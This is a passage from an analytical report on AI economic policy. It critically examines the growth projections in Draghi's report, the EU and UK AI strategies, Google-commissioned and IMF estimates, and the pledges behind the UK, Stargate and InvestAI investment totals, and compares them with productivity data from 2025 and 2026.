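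Draghi sees AI as a second chance for Europe. He thinks the world is on the edge of another digital revolution, and that Europe can avoid repeating its mistake if it moves quickly. The need is urgent because the EU's workforce will be shrinking by close to 2 million people a year by 2040. If productivity keeps growing at 0.7 percent a year, its average since 2015, that will only be enough to keep GDP constant until 2050.

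This is a serious argument by analogy, but it shows only that missing one technology was expensive, and doesn't estimate how much the next one is worth. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, also objected that Draghi starts from a very narrow measure of the digital industries, only 5.5 percent of the EU's GDP, when digital technology affects every industry. That seems only partly fair, since Draghi writes at length about AI in drug development, car making and energy. If Bruegel is right, though, getting ordinary firms to use AI, wherever it was built, matters more than having European AI champions.

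The size of the American lead also depends on how GDP is measured. At 2015 prices, the gap in total GDP widened from slightly more than 15 percent in 2002 to 30 percent in 2023. Adjusted for differences in price levels between the two economies, the gap was 12 percent. Draghi says in a footnote that the figures are only indicative.

### The figures for AI itself

Draghi gives no figure for AI's effect on the whole economy. He calls the estimates "still uncertain" and refers readers to Acemoglu's paper, which puts the gain in TFP at under 1 percent over ten years. If that paper, the only economy-wide study he cites on the point, is correct, AI would be a minor part of the answer to Europe's problem. He doesn't discuss this and moves straight on to "clear signs" that AI will revolutionise several industries.

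Two unsourced sums of money follow. The first is a gain of $60–110 billion a year from AI in the pharmaceutical and medical device industries. The range matches a worldwide estimate by the consultancy McKinsey, but it appears in a passage about industries in which Europe specialises, so a reader could easily take it for a European gain. The second is $13 billion for the energy sector, which is the market value of future AI applications. That is what AI suppliers, many of them selling from outside Europe, might earn from energy companies. It doesn't measure how much cheaper or more plentiful energy would become.

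Draghi is more careful with the evidence on jobs. He cites American research that found language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80 percent of workers, and at least half the tasks of almost 20 percent. Acemoglu took his exposure figure from the same research.

Draghi calls for extra investment of about 5 percent of GDP a year, partly funded with public money. He reports that if TFP were 2 percent higher within ten years, that alone could cover up to a third of the public spending required. This figure isn't specific to AI, but it shows that even a modest productivity gain would matter to European budgets.

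### What the Commission's own texts added

The Competitiveness Compass offered no AI growth projection of its own. The AI Continent Action Plan promised productivity gains but did not quantify them. Its two large sums are €360 billion in trade and InvestAI's €200 billion in investment.

In October 2025 the European Commission wrote in the Apply AI Strategy that AI offered a "unique window of opportunity" to accelerate productivity growth. The main text, which has 94 footnotes, contains no growth estimate. Most of its figures are adoption rates. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 13.5 percent of businesses and 12.6 percent of small and medium-sized ones used AI. In a survey by Cedefop, the EU's vocational training agency, 67 percent of workers said AI had helped them do tasks faster. The strategy also cites surveys of public managers, telecom operators and farmers.

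Adoption rates are an input to growth estimates, and the share of firms using AI is not a very good one. Eurostat reported that 30 percent of large EU businesses and 7 percent of smaller ones used AI in 2023. Smaller firms employ about 62 percent of workers, so roughly 16 percent of workers (0.38 × 30 + 0.62 × 7) were employed by a firm that used AI, well above the share of firms that used it. Neither figure measures whether the firms used AI for anything important.

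The Commission seems to know that it lacks the evidence. The strategy sets up an AI Observatory to develop indicators of AI's impact on different industries and on jobs. The Commission plans to use this monitoring to propose a target for public and private investment in AI. A spending target is easier to set than a productivity target, but it is also easier to meet without producing any benefit.

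| Kind of figure | Document | Figure | Source given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Draghi | No number; estimates "still uncertain" | Acemoglu |
| Growth | AI Continent Action Plan | Productivity gains, no number | None |
| Growth | Apply AI Strategy | Faster productivity growth, no number | None |
| Industry value | Draghi | $60–110 billion a year, pharmaceuticals and medical devices | None |
| Industry value | Draghi | $13 billion market for AI in energy | None |
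| Adoption | Draghi | 30% of large firms, 7% of smaller ones | Eurostat |
| Adoption | Apply AI Strategy | 13.5% of firms | Eurostat |
| Spending | Apply AI Strategy | About €1 billion | The Commission's own programmes |
| Gap with the US | Draghi | Output per hour below 80% of the US level | Academic data on long-run productivity |

Leaving out the number was defensible, as it was in Washington, but the Commission also asserted the gains with complete confidence. If its officials thought the effect was too uncertain to estimate, they should presumably have been less sure that it was large.

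### How 8 percent of GDP entered the debate

Implement Consulting Group's *The economic opportunity of AI in the EU* (2024) came out in the same month as Draghi's report, and the consultants present it as a companion to his. They quote Draghi repeatedly on regulation, research spending and the productivity gap, and supply the economy-wide figure that he declined to give. But they did the work between November 2023 and May 2024, before his report existed, so they did not design the estimate to answer his questions.

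The disclaimer resembles the one in Public First's British report for Google, but Implement adds that it used third-party data that Google provided and relied on information from Google without checking it independently.

The method is Goldman Sachs's, applied to European data. The consultants matched American occupations to European ones and found that AI would help 61 percent of workers, leave 32 percent unaffected and put 7 percent in jobs so exposed that they might have to move, almost the same shares as in the United States. They then added up three effects:

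€1.0–1.1 trillion (workers who use AI produce more) + €300–350 billion (displaced workers produce something else) − €50–100 billion (their new jobs are less productive) ≈ €1.2–1.4 trillion

About four-fifths of the total comes from the first term. Goldman Sachs based its version of that term on firm studies. The consultants chart five such studies, which found gains in labour productivity growth of 2.0 to 6.8 percentage points a year, and warn that early adopters' results "cannot be extrapolated to the general effects of AI on productivity". The warning is sound, but it applies to the method they borrowed from Goldman Sachs. Britain's 1.5 percentage points and the EU's 8 percent both trace back to that method.

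The 8 percent is how much larger GDP would be after ten years, which averages about 0.8 percentage points of extra growth a year. The study also gives a figure of 1.4 percentage points, but only for the peak year. Applying 1.4 points to all ten years would give a gain of about 15 percent, nearly double the study's estimate. The study's wording makes such mistakes more likely, because it also calls the 8 percent an "annual contribution".

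Near the end, Implement makes a stronger claim, that AI will bring "a permanently higher growth rate". Nothing in the published method supports this. Implement assumes that adoption follows an S-curve over 20 to 25 years, with the largest effect on growth in the middle. On that path, the boost fades once firms have finished adopting AI, so output ends up higher, but its growth rate does not.

The study has four main scenarios:

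| Scenario | Rise in GDP after ten years |
|---|---|
| AI is more powerful than assumed | 10% |
| Widespread adoption | 8% |
| Widespread adoption, but displaced workers don't find good new jobs | 5% |
| Adoption comes five years late | 2% |

Most of the missing 6 percent in the last row is only postponed. In year ten, a late adopter is still on the early, slow part of the S-curve, and five years later it would be roughly where the others had been. Europe would lose the extra output of the years in between, which is probably a large amount, but it would not be permanently 6 percent poorer.

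### Is 8 percent a reasonable number?

The estimated average of 0.8 points a year falls within the OECD's medium scenario for the G7 countries and matches the lower end of the range Aghion and Bunel inferred from electricity and computers. The consultants stated their assumptions openly, published the unfavourable scenarios beside the favourable one, and assumed no change in total employment. They kept Goldman's cut-off for how difficult a task AI could handle, which was a judgement about the models of 2023. AI has become much more capable since then, so the 10 percent scenario deserves more weight now than when they wrote it.

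Implement's main scenario assumes widespread adoption within ten years, but there was little evidence that Europe was on course for it. Implement relied on polling by Public First, in which the share of businesses not using AI fell from 38 percent in 2023 to 23 percent in 2024. That implies that 77 percent used AI in 2024, when Eurostat counted 13.5 percent. Part of the difference is probably that a manager who has tried a chatbot may tell a pollster that the company uses AI even if it has not adopted any. Implement itself reported elsewhere in the study that 11 percent of EU companies used AI.

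The 8 percent is also a gross figure, and the consultants concede that it may overlap with growth that ordinary forecasts already include. Adding it to a forecast for 2034 could therefore count some growth twice.

AI doesn't close the EU's GDP gap with the United States, which is the most awkward finding for a competitiveness argument. In the main scenario the United States gains 9 percent and the EU 8 percent, and the American lead in total GDP grows from 16 percent in 2023 to 23 percent in 2034. Even if Europe gets the 10 percent gain, the lead grows to 21 percent. This is partly because the EU's working-age population will fall by 7 percent over the period while America's rises by 1 percent.

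According to figures that Implement collected, output per hour has grown by 1.1 percent a year in both the EU and the United States since 2010. Total hours worked grew by 1.1 percent a year in the United States and by 0.3 percent in the EU. The US economy pulled further ahead after 2010 mainly because its total hours grew faster, while most of the productivity gap dates from the fifteen years before that. AI could still make Europeans much richer than they would otherwise be, which is a good enough reason to want it, but it is unlikely to help the EU catch up because the United States can buy it too.

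### Did any official text cite it?

The study came out after Draghi's report and quotes it, so Draghi could not have cited the study. The Apply AI Strategy doesn't cite it either, and the AI Continent Action Plan contains no growth figure that could have come from it. In Britain, by contrast, the government's plan included a Google-commissioned estimate.

Some of the study's policy advice matches the Commission's, including more computing power for start-ups, help for small firms and a larger role for AI in public services. Draghi had recommended some of this too, so the overlap is weak evidence of influence. Implement also asked for fewer barriers to digital trade with the United States and copyright rules that "support innovation and creativity", and it referred readers to Google's policy agenda for details.

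### The IMF's estimate for Europe

In April 2025, Misch, Park and colleagues published an independent estimate for Europe in the IMF working paper *AI and Productivity in Europe*. They applied Acemoglu's task-based formula to 31 European countries. They pooled existing evidence on which tasks AI could automate in the near term, used statistical relationships to predict how far each country would adopt AI, and ran many combinations of these inputs.

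The IMF working paper "AI and Productivity in Europe" found that AI would raise TFP in Europe by a modest 1 percent or so in total over five years. That is about 0.2 points a year, roughly three times Acemoglu's estimate for the United States. The gains were much larger in richer countries, probably in part because high wages make it more profitable to automate work.

If the IMF economists' pace continued for a second five years, TFP would be about 2 percent higher after ten years, and GDP might rise by up to 3 percent with the extra investment that usually follows. The Google-commissioned estimate of 8 percent, or €1.2 trillion, is still nearly three times as large. But Draghi said a 2 percent TFP gain over ten years could cover up to a third of the public spending he wanted.

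The paper became better known for its finding on regulation. Misch and colleagues estimated that rules on who may do certain jobs, on AI safety and on data privacy could together reduce the gains by over 30 percent. This holds if the rules cut AI exposure by half in the tasks, occupations and industries they affect. The half is an assumption. In the task formula the gain is proportional to exposure, so halving exposure in regulated work can remove 30 percent of the total only if regulated work accounts for about 60 percent of the gains:

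0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3

The economists showed that most of the potential gain lies in work that some rule covers. This is not very surprising, because AI is good at the kind of work that doctors, lawyers, bankers and civil servants do. The economists did not show how much those rules hold AI back. If the rules cut exposure by 10 percent instead of 50, the loss would be about 6 percent of the gains.

The 30 percent combines the effects of EU law and national rules, so it doesn't estimate the effect of the AI Act alone. The national rules include requirements that only a licensed professional may do a job, which many countries adopted long before AI was a concern. Repealing part of the AI Act therefore wouldn't recover the whole amount. The formula also leaves out any benefits of the rules, such as a patient's willingness to trust a diagnosis that a doctor has checked.

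### What the Digital Omnibus was supposed to save

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. In its press release of 19 November, it claimed the package would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The amendments to the AI Act, which delay the duties for high-risk AI systems, have been in force since July 2026.

Administrative costs are the costs of paperwork, such as writing documentation, registering products and reporting to regulators. Commission officials normally estimate them with what the EU calls the standard cost model, which multiplies the time a task takes by the wage of the person who does it, the number of firms affected and the number of times a year they do it:

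saving = hours saved per task × hourly labour cost × number of firms × times per year

As an illustration, a change that spared 10,000 firms 50 hours of paperwork a year would save €20 million a year if staff time cost €40 an hour. The calculation is easy to check if officials publish the inputs, but the result depends heavily on how many firms they think the law covers, and nobody knows that very well for a law whose main duties have not yet applied.

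The €5 billion also covers changes to data protection, website cookies, access to data and the reporting of cyber incidents, so it is not the saving from delaying the AI duties. The press release gave a figure for one change to the AI Act, saying that extending simpler documentation and other concessions from small firms to somewhat larger ones would save at least €225 million a year. A delay mostly postpones costs, so companies save the expense of complying in the meantime and little after that.

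None of this is a growth estimate. Spread over about three years, €5 billion is less than €2 billion a year in an economy of about €18 trillion, or around 0.01 percent of GDP. If Misch and colleagues were right about the 30 percent, removing every rule they considered would be worth about 0.3 percent of GDP after five years, or more than €50 billion a year. The Commission's headline figure is based on paperwork hours, so it leaves out any gain from faster adoption, which supporters could reasonably argue is the Omnibus's main benefit and which may well be. It also leaves out any harm that the delayed duties would have prevented.

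## What did the governments' investment totals count?

The largest sums in opportunity-first AI policy are amounts that companies say they will spend. By November 2025 the British government was claiming £78 billion. The companies behind the American Stargate project promised $500 billion, and the European Commission hoped to mobilise €200 billion. Most of this is private money, spread over several years, and some of it was already planned before politicians announced it. The totals don't measure growth. Building a data centre does raise GDP, but by much less than the centre costs, because most of the money goes on computer hardware that all three economies largely import.

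### Britain: from £14 billion to £78 billion

Plans from three companies made up the £14 billion and 13,250 jobs that the UK government announced alongside Clifford's plan in January 2025. Vantage Data Centers planned to spend over £12 billion and create over 11,500 jobs, but gave no end date. Nscale, a British data-centre company, announced an investment of $2.5 billion (about £2 billion) over three years. Kyndryl, an IT services firm, promised up to 1,000 jobs in Liverpool over three years, but gave no investment figure. Vantage accounted for about six-sevenths of both the money and the jobs.

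That leaves about 750 jobs for Nscale. Its main project was a data centre at Loughton in Essex, which will bring 250 permanent jobs if it opens, according to *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (Ingham, 2026). The other 500 were presumably construction jobs.

Ministers said the £14 billion came on top of an earlier £25 billion. In the same press release, they described the £25 billion both as AI investment announced at the International Investment Summit in October 2024 and as data-centre investment announced since the government took office that July. The second description is probably right, since Amazon's cloud business, for example, had announced £8 billion over five years in September, before the summit. Amazon's sum also covers "building, operating, and maintaining" data centres, so part of it is running costs, which statisticians do not count as investment.

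The two sums add up to £39 billion, and ten months later the total had doubled. In a press release of 20 November 2025, *AI to power national renewal as government announces billions of additional investment*, the UK government wrote that companies had "invested" more than £78 billion in British AI since July 2024, and that private commitments in the past month alone came to £24.25 billion. It did not itemise either figure. The investments it named come to about £32 billion if one counts all of AI Pathfinder's £18 billion programme, and about £14 billion if one counts only the £150 million that the company was starting with. Neither total matches £24.25 billion.

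"Invested" was the wrong word for the November package, because work was still under way "to secure an investor" to help deliver its biggest project, according to officials' notes at the end. That project was a £10 billion AI Growth Zone (an area with faster planning approval and grid access) in South Wales, with Vantage and Microsoft as partners. The £10 billion may also overlap with older pledges, since Vantage's £12 billion pledge from January already included a very large campus in Wales.

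Companies use the term "investment" loosely. In September 2025 Microsoft promised to spend $30 billion (£22 billion) in Britain by 2028, but only $15 billion of that was capital spending. The rest presumably pays for staff and other running costs. Part of the $30 billion was for a supercomputer with more than 23,000 Nvidia processors at Loughton, a site Nscale had already pledged to build. If Nscale was paying for the building and Microsoft for the processors, the two pledges covered separate spending. Otherwise, Britain's total counted some of the money twice.

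### What Britain has to show for it

Nscale had signed a contract to build the Loughton site by 2026. In October 2026 it learned that the site would not get grid power until the 2030s, and the BBC reported that Microsoft had ended its involvement. Nscale told the BBC it remained committed to the site and was looking for other sources of power.

The government's one-year update on Clifford's plan, from January 2026, credits five AI Growth Zones with "generating £28.2 billion in investment" and creating more than 15,000 jobs. The jobs total must include at least 5,000 in South Wales that officials had said two months earlier would be created over the next decade, some of them in construction. In August 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026) announced £300 million for one of the five zones. This is progress, but it is about 1 percent of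 the £28.2 billion.

Some of the infrastructure was built. CoreWeave, an American cloud company, said in January 2025 that it already had two large British data centres running, and Isambard-AI, a publicly funded supercomputer in Bristol, opened that July. Public funding is small compared with the pledges. The government has committed £2 billion to expand public computing by 2030 and up to £500 million to back British AI companies. Each Growth Zone gets £5 million for local adoption and skills, and zones in Scotland and north-east England also get discounted energy, a further subsidy.

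Official statistics on digital infrastructure are the best check on the £78 billion. Stan (2026), in *UK digital infrastructure just tripled on paper, not on site*, reports that the Office for National Statistics put this investment at £11.2 billion in 2025. That was three times the old measure, because the statisticians had changed their method, and 4 percent less than in 2024. Spread evenly over five years, £78 billion would be nearly £16 billion a year, which is more than the measured total for the whole country. Large projects start slowly, so a weak 2025 doesn't prove that the money will never come. But investment would not have fallen if companies had already spent the £78 billion.

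Britain's queue for grid connections suggests that planned investment may be a poor guide to what gets built. Ofgem, the energy regulator, found that contracted requests for connections had tripled to 125 gigawatts in the seven months to June 2025, with data centres making up at least 80 gigawatts. To deter speculative projects, it has proposed a refundable fee of £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt, which it equates to 2.5 to 7.5 percent of the average project's cost. That implies a cost of about £9.5 million per megawatt, or about £760 billion for the data centres in the queue. This is roughly a quarter of Britain's annual GDP, and nobody expects developers to build all of them.

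### Stargate and InvestAI

OpenAI, the Japanese investment group SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment fund MGX launched Stargate at the White House on 21 January 2025. It was a plan to spend $500 billion over four years on computing for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately. The money was private, and President Trump hosted the event and promised help with energy supplies. Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, said within hours that the partners did not have the money. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, denied this.

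Builders had started on Stargate's first site, in Abilene, Texas, in 2024, before the project was announced. Stargate also moved faster than Loughton. By September 2025, part of the Abilene site was running, and the partners had named five more sites and put planned spending at more than $400 billion over three years. Most of the $500 billion still depended on money they had yet to raise.

American technology companies were already spending on this scale without Stargate. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, count $245 billion of capital spending by eight large companies in 2024 and more than $275 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Stargate's $500 billion averages $125 billion a year over four years. Oracle is one of the eight, so adding Stargate to their spending would count some of the same data centres twice.

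Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, announced InvestAI at the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025 as an initiative to "mobilise" €200 billion. A group of companies and investors had promised to invest €150 billion of this in European AI over five years. The other €50 billion was to come from the EU, and the Commission said the first public money would come from existing programmes. "Mobilise" is accurate but generous, since most of the money was not the EU's and at least part of the EU's share was already in the budget.

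The Commission set aside €20 billion of the total for AI gigafactories, the very large computing centres in its April plan. By June 2025, 76 groups had expressed interest in building them. The gigafactories were still plans in late 2026.

### How a data centre enters GDP

Economists add up GDP from spending like this:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Imports are subtracted in the GDP formula because the other terms include things made abroad, and GDP includes only what a country produces itself. If a company buys an imported server for $3 million, investment and imports both rise by $3 million, and GDP does not change.

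Carpinelli and colleagues at the Bank of Italy estimate that a modern AI data centre costs about $4.5 million per rack of servers. The rack itself costs $3 million, land costs $0.12 million, and the building, electrical systems, cooling and other items come to about $1.4 million. Buying land adds nothing to GDP because nobody produces it. If the rack is imported and everything else is made at home, the $4.5 million of spending adds about $1.4 million to GDP, or less than a third. On the same proportions, a £2 billion data centre in Britain would add about £600 million over the years of construction.

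The American share is somewhat higher because companies such as Nvidia, which has no British equivalent, design the chips and earn large profits on them. Those profits belong in American GDP even when a factory in Taiwan makes the chips.

Construction need not raise productivity, since an electrician wiring a data centre produces no more per hour than one wiring a hospital.

Once the data centre opens, it adds to GDP in a second way, by selling computing. A personal ChatGPT subscription counts as consumption, and a foreign firm renting American servers counts as an export. OpenAI training a model on Amazon's computers counts as investment in research. But when a car maker buys the same service, the service is an input to making cars. GDP then rises only if the car maker produces more or better cars as a result, which is the kind of gain the productivity projections cover.

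### Did AI investment add 1.3 points to American growth?

Two other figures in the paper by the Council of Economic Advisers come close to reproducing its unexplained estimate of 1.3 percent, at an annualised rate, for the first half of 2025. Investment in information-processing equipment and software grew at an annual rate of 28 percent in that half-year, and made up a quarter of all US investment. Private fixed investment is about 17.5 percent of GDP, so this category is about 4.4 percent:

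28% × 4.4% ≈ 1.2%

If this is roughly what the Council did, it counted all business computers and software as AI and did not subtract imports. Carpinelli and colleagues use the same broad category but subtract imports.

| Contribution to annualised US growth, percentage points | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology investment, minus technology imports | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Output of technology industries | 0.5 | 0.7 | Not yet available |
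| Consumer spending | 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Total GDP growth | −0.6 | 3.8 | 4.3 |

In the first quarter, technology investment contributed more than 1 percentage point to growth before imports were subtracted and about 0.3 points afterwards. The average for the first half, net of imports, is 0.45 points. Measuring what technology industries produced gives about 0.6, although this also includes sales from data centres that were already open. The Council's figure is therefore two to three times too high as a measure of what the boom added to American output, though it is a reasonable measure of how much more American companies spent.

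The true contribution could be somewhat above 0.45. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that statisticians may record some AI servers as everyday inputs instead of investment, and may miss profits that American firms earn on chips made abroad. Imports of computers and related equipment also grew at an annualised 236 percent in the first quarter, probably in part because companies were stocking up before tariffs. Hardware in a warehouse counts as an import before it counts as technology investment, so stockpiling would make the first-quarter figure too low. None of these corrections seems likely to triple the average.

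Adding 0.45 percentage points to annualized growth for six months makes the economy a little over 0.2 percent larger, so the Council had even less reason to dismiss the lowest long-run estimates.

### Confidence and later gains

Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, answered complaints like these by calling the November 2025 pledges "a vote of confidence in the UK". Ministers also argued that it is unfair to judge data centres by what they add during construction, because their gains come after they open.

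There is good evidence for the second answer. In October 2025, cloud companies charged $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year to rent out a rack that costs $4.5 million to install and about $0.2 million a year to run. Even allowing for discounts and idle time, Carpinelli and colleagues think a data centre pays for itself in about a year. They conclude that sales from the new centres could soon add as much to GDP as the investment did. This depends on customers continuing to want all the computing on offer at those prices, and on most of it going to final users, which the economists assume because nobody publishes the share that does.

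Britain would gain less from this investment than the United States would. Rent from a data centre in Essex counts in British GDP whoever owns it, but an American owner's profits belong to American shareholders. Not every operator earns its money back quickly, either. Nscale lost $1 billion in the first half of 2026 on revenue of $140.6 million, although any company building this fast would probably lose money.

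Money that investors have handed over is better evidence of confidence than a pledge, which is easy to make and easy to drop. Investment Week's *UK AI investment hits record £4.6bn in 'landmark' Q2* (2026) reported record share purchases in British AI companies between April and June 2026, making up 57 percent of all such investment in the country. Kendall's successors could fairly point to that, though they would be speaking for a different government. Saran's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (2026) reported that by July 2026 Burnham's government was disbanding Kendall's department, and the House of Lords was pressing the government to explain its plans for AI funding.

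AI share prices fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. If rising investment showed that investors were confident, falling prices suggest they have become less so, and governments that relied on investors' judgement in 2025 can't easily ignore that. The fall doesn't show that the data centres will be unprofitable, since share prices had risen a long way and investors can be wrong in both directions. But it makes money harder to raise, and the companies that depend most on raising it are smaller ones without other businesses to fall back on, such as Nscale, which filed for a New York share listing in September 2026. Carpinelli and colleagues had identified such companies as the most vulnerable if demand disappointed. Microsoft, which can pay for data centres out of its profits, left Loughton in the same weeks that share prices fell, but the reported delay to the site's grid connection is a more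 likely reason.

AI data centres would leave less of use after a crash than the cables laid during the internet bubble did, though defenders of the boom often compare the two. About two-thirds of a data centre's cost is servers, which newer hardware may make obsolete within a few years. Most of the rest is buildings, cooling and power connections, which last longer.

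## How do the projections compare with the evidence of 2025 and 2026?

American businesses outside farming produced 2.1 percent more per hour in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is about half a point above the 1.5 percent that Furman treats as the recent norm, and the difference is within the range the OECD's economists expect AI to add. These figures alone do not show that the projected gains from AI have arrived.

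The timing of the US productivity pick-up doesn't fit very well with AI as its cause, because the pick-up came before most firms adopted AI. Haver Analytics' *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* dates it to the beginning of 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out, and puts growth from then until autumn 2025 at 2.7 percent a year. Hardly any firm can have reorganised its work around generative AI by early 2023. Growth has also slowed as more firms have taken up AI, from 3.0 percent in 2024 to 2.2 percent in 2025 on the first estimate, according to the CME Group's *US* page on productivity and costs, though other things may have pulled it down in those years.

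The quarterly figures are worse evidence because they swung within a year in ways that changes in AI's usefulness do not explain. Output per hour grew at an annualised 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2025 but was only 1.9 percent higher than a year earlier. The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* reported the 4.9 percent figure alongside heavy business investment in AI. In the first quarter of 2026 the annualised rate was 0.3 percent, revised down from the Bureau's first estimate of 0.8 percent (Quartz, 2026). By the third quarter it was 3.6 percent, though only 0.3 percent in manufacturing, and the Bureau gave no reasons for the change, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026).

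Economists can misjudge productivity growth even after a quarter has ended, as those polled by Reuters did when they expected 3.0 percent for the third quarter of 2025. The figures are also revised. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked for six consecutive quarters and left output unchanged. Together with strong growth in the final quarter of 2025, this raised average productivity growth over the current business cycle from 2.0 to 2.2 percent, an increase larger than CBO's entire allowance for AI.

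How long would it take to see AI in such data? Suppose that productivity growth in a typical year strays about 1 percentage point from its trend for reasons unrelated to AI. A common rule of thumb is that an effect should be twice as large as the remaining noise before anyone believes in it, and the noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of years:

years needed ≈ (2 × yearly noise ÷ AI's boost)²

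A boost of 1.5 points would show up after about two years, a boost of 0.5 points after 16, and a boost of 0.1 points after 400. Even these estimates are optimistic, because they assume that economists know what growth would have been without AI. The statistics for 2025 and 2026 can therefore count against the largest projections but have almost no bearing on the small ones.

### Britain's past growth changed by more than AI is supposed to add

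In September 2026 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) published a new way of counting the hours people work. It had relied on a household survey, and it now combines several sources and assumes that workers take all their holiday. Estimated average hours fell sharply while output hardly changed, so estimated growth in output per hour between 2010 and 2024 rose from 0.4 to 1.0 percent a year, according to the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published in October. Growth in output per worker rose only from 0.6 to 0.7 percent a year, because the revision mainly reflects shorter hours.

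The Industrial Strategy Advisory Council's figure of 0.9 percent a year since 2007 is close to the new estimate. The revision of 0.6 points a year came entirely from re-estimating past growth, and it is larger than the bottom of the OECD's range for AI in Britain. It also raises the growth rate needed to match the IMF's projection of an extra 1.5 points a year, from 1.9 percent on the old trend to 2.5 percent on the new one.

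The OBR also looked for AI in the figures for separate industries. Its reasoning was that companies producing AI services should speed up first, followed by the industries that use them most. These are some of its results for output per worker, in percent a year:

| Industry | 2016–2019 | Late 2024 to mid-2026 | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and communication | 5.6 | 7.6 | +2.0 |
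| Professional, scientific and technical | 1.1 | 3.7 | +2.6 |
| Hotels and restaurants | 1.1 | 3.2 | +2.1 |
| Finance and insurance | 2.5 | 0.3 | −2.2 |
| Administrative and support services | 1.2 | −1.3 | −2.5 |
| Education | 1.8 | −1.7 | −3.5 |

The industry data are weak evidence of an effect from AI. The top two rows cover the industries where an effect should appear, but hotels and restaurants sped up by about as much as consultants and engineers compared with before the pandemic, which AI is unlikely to explain. Finance is among the industries most exposed to AI in the OECD's work, yet it is still well below its old pace. The OBR's economists warn that industry data are volatile over such short periods, and they decline to draw a conclusion. The evidence is a little stronger for information and communication, where growth was 7.6 percent, but the industry had already managed 5.6 percent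 before generative AI existed.

### What each projection needs by now

The table below adds each projected boost from AI to an assumed rate of growth without it. That rate is 1.5 percent a year for the United States and 0.4 to 1.0 percent for Britain, depending on the historical period used.

| Projection | Growth it implies | Growth so far |
|---|---|---|
| US, Acemoglu | Output per hour up 1.6–1.7% a year | About 2% |
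| US, OECD scenarios | 1.9–2.8% | About 2% |
| US, Goldman Sachs scenario | 3.0% | About 2% |
| US, Aldasoro and colleagues | 3.3–5.3% | About 2% |
| UK, IMF best case | 1.9–2.5% | Trend below 1%, on the OBR's figures |
| UK, £400 billion by 2030 | GDP up 2.6% a year | 1.4% in 2025, about 1¼% in 2026 |

Two years at about 2 percent are a poor match for the Goldman Sachs scenario and a very poor match for the top of Aldasoro and colleagues' range. Neither is refuted, because both describe an economy that has already taken up AI. Goldman's ten years start when about half of businesses use generative AI. Business surveys put adoption of any kind of AI in mid-2025 at 36 percent in the United States, 37 percent in the EU and 34 percent in Britain, according to Bellon and colleagues. The IMF's best case for Britain assumed full adoption, and the ONS found in September 2026 that 30 percent of British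 businesses used at least one type of AI, up from 15 percent two years earlier. (That the later survey gives the lower British figure says a good deal about how well anyone can measure adoption.)

The £400 billion is easier to test because it has a date. On the more modest reading, 2.6 percent is Britain's total annual growth rate from 2024, with AI included. The economy grew by 1.4 percent in 2025, according to the March edition of the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), and the October edition puts growth at about 1¼ percent in 2026. To catch up, the economy would have to grow by about 3.2 percent a year from 2027 to 2030, but the OBR expects 1 percent in 2027. If AI was supposed to add the whole 2.6 percent on top of ordinary growth, the target is even further away.

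The British government's newer estimate can barely be tested yet. On its middle path, the share of firms making serious use of AI rises from 5 percent in 2024 to about 8 percent in 2026, which implies a gain of roughly 0.3 points a year so far. By the rule of thumb above, confirming a gain of that size would take more than 40 years.

There is even less to check for Europe, because the Commission never gave a rate. The IMF estimates a 1 percent gain in TFP over five years, which would add perhaps 0.3 points a year to growth in output per hour. That growth has averaged 0.7 percent since 2015. The study that Google commissioned, which gave the 8 percent figure, assumes that adoption starts slowly, so weak European growth in 2026 would not contradict it.

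### What happens inside firms

The large gains come from experiments on particular tasks. Bellon and colleagues cite studies from 2023 in which AI raised productivity by 15 to 55 percent, and Merali's experiment found a rise of 81 percent. But a review for the Federal Reserve of the American evidence up to mid-2026 found only small effects on the whole economy.

Both findings can be right. In an invented example, three firms in ten use AI, and their staff use it for a tenth of their working time and do that part 25 percent faster. Those staff save 2 percent of their hours, and the economy saves 0.6 percent. If they do that part 81 percent faster, which is Merali's figure, the economy saves 1.3 percent. A large gain in the laboratory therefore becomes much smaller across the economy when people use the tool for a small part of the week.

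The gains from AI also depend on what firms use it for. A survey of businesses in Britain, the United States, Germany and Australia by Yotzov and others (2026), which Bellon and colleagues cite, found that British firms used AI more than average for processing data and images and for robotics, but less than average for generating text with language models. Most of the experiments that economists rely on tested text tools. A British factory that uses a camera to spot defects counts as an adopter, but a study of call-centre staff is a poor guide to what the factory gained.

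In its June 2026 paper on AI adoption, the UK government reported that 71 percent of firms named a lack of identified uses as a barrier and 60 percent named a lack of skills. It also cited ONS data showing that the best-managed firms are about ten times as likely to adopt AI as others. Ministers meant this to encourage managers, but it also makes AI's effect harder to estimate. Well-managed firms tend to grow faster anyway, so the firm studies behind the Goldman Sachs and IMF figures probably attribute to AI some of the growth that came from good management.

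Hao and colleagues (2026), whose work Bazzichi and colleagues summarise, studied papers published from 1980 to 2025 and found that natural scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not. Ambitious scientists with large laboratories are presumably quicker to adopt AI, so the tool itself may not explain the whole difference. The range of topics also narrowed by 4.6 percent, perhaps because AI works best where there is already plenty of data.

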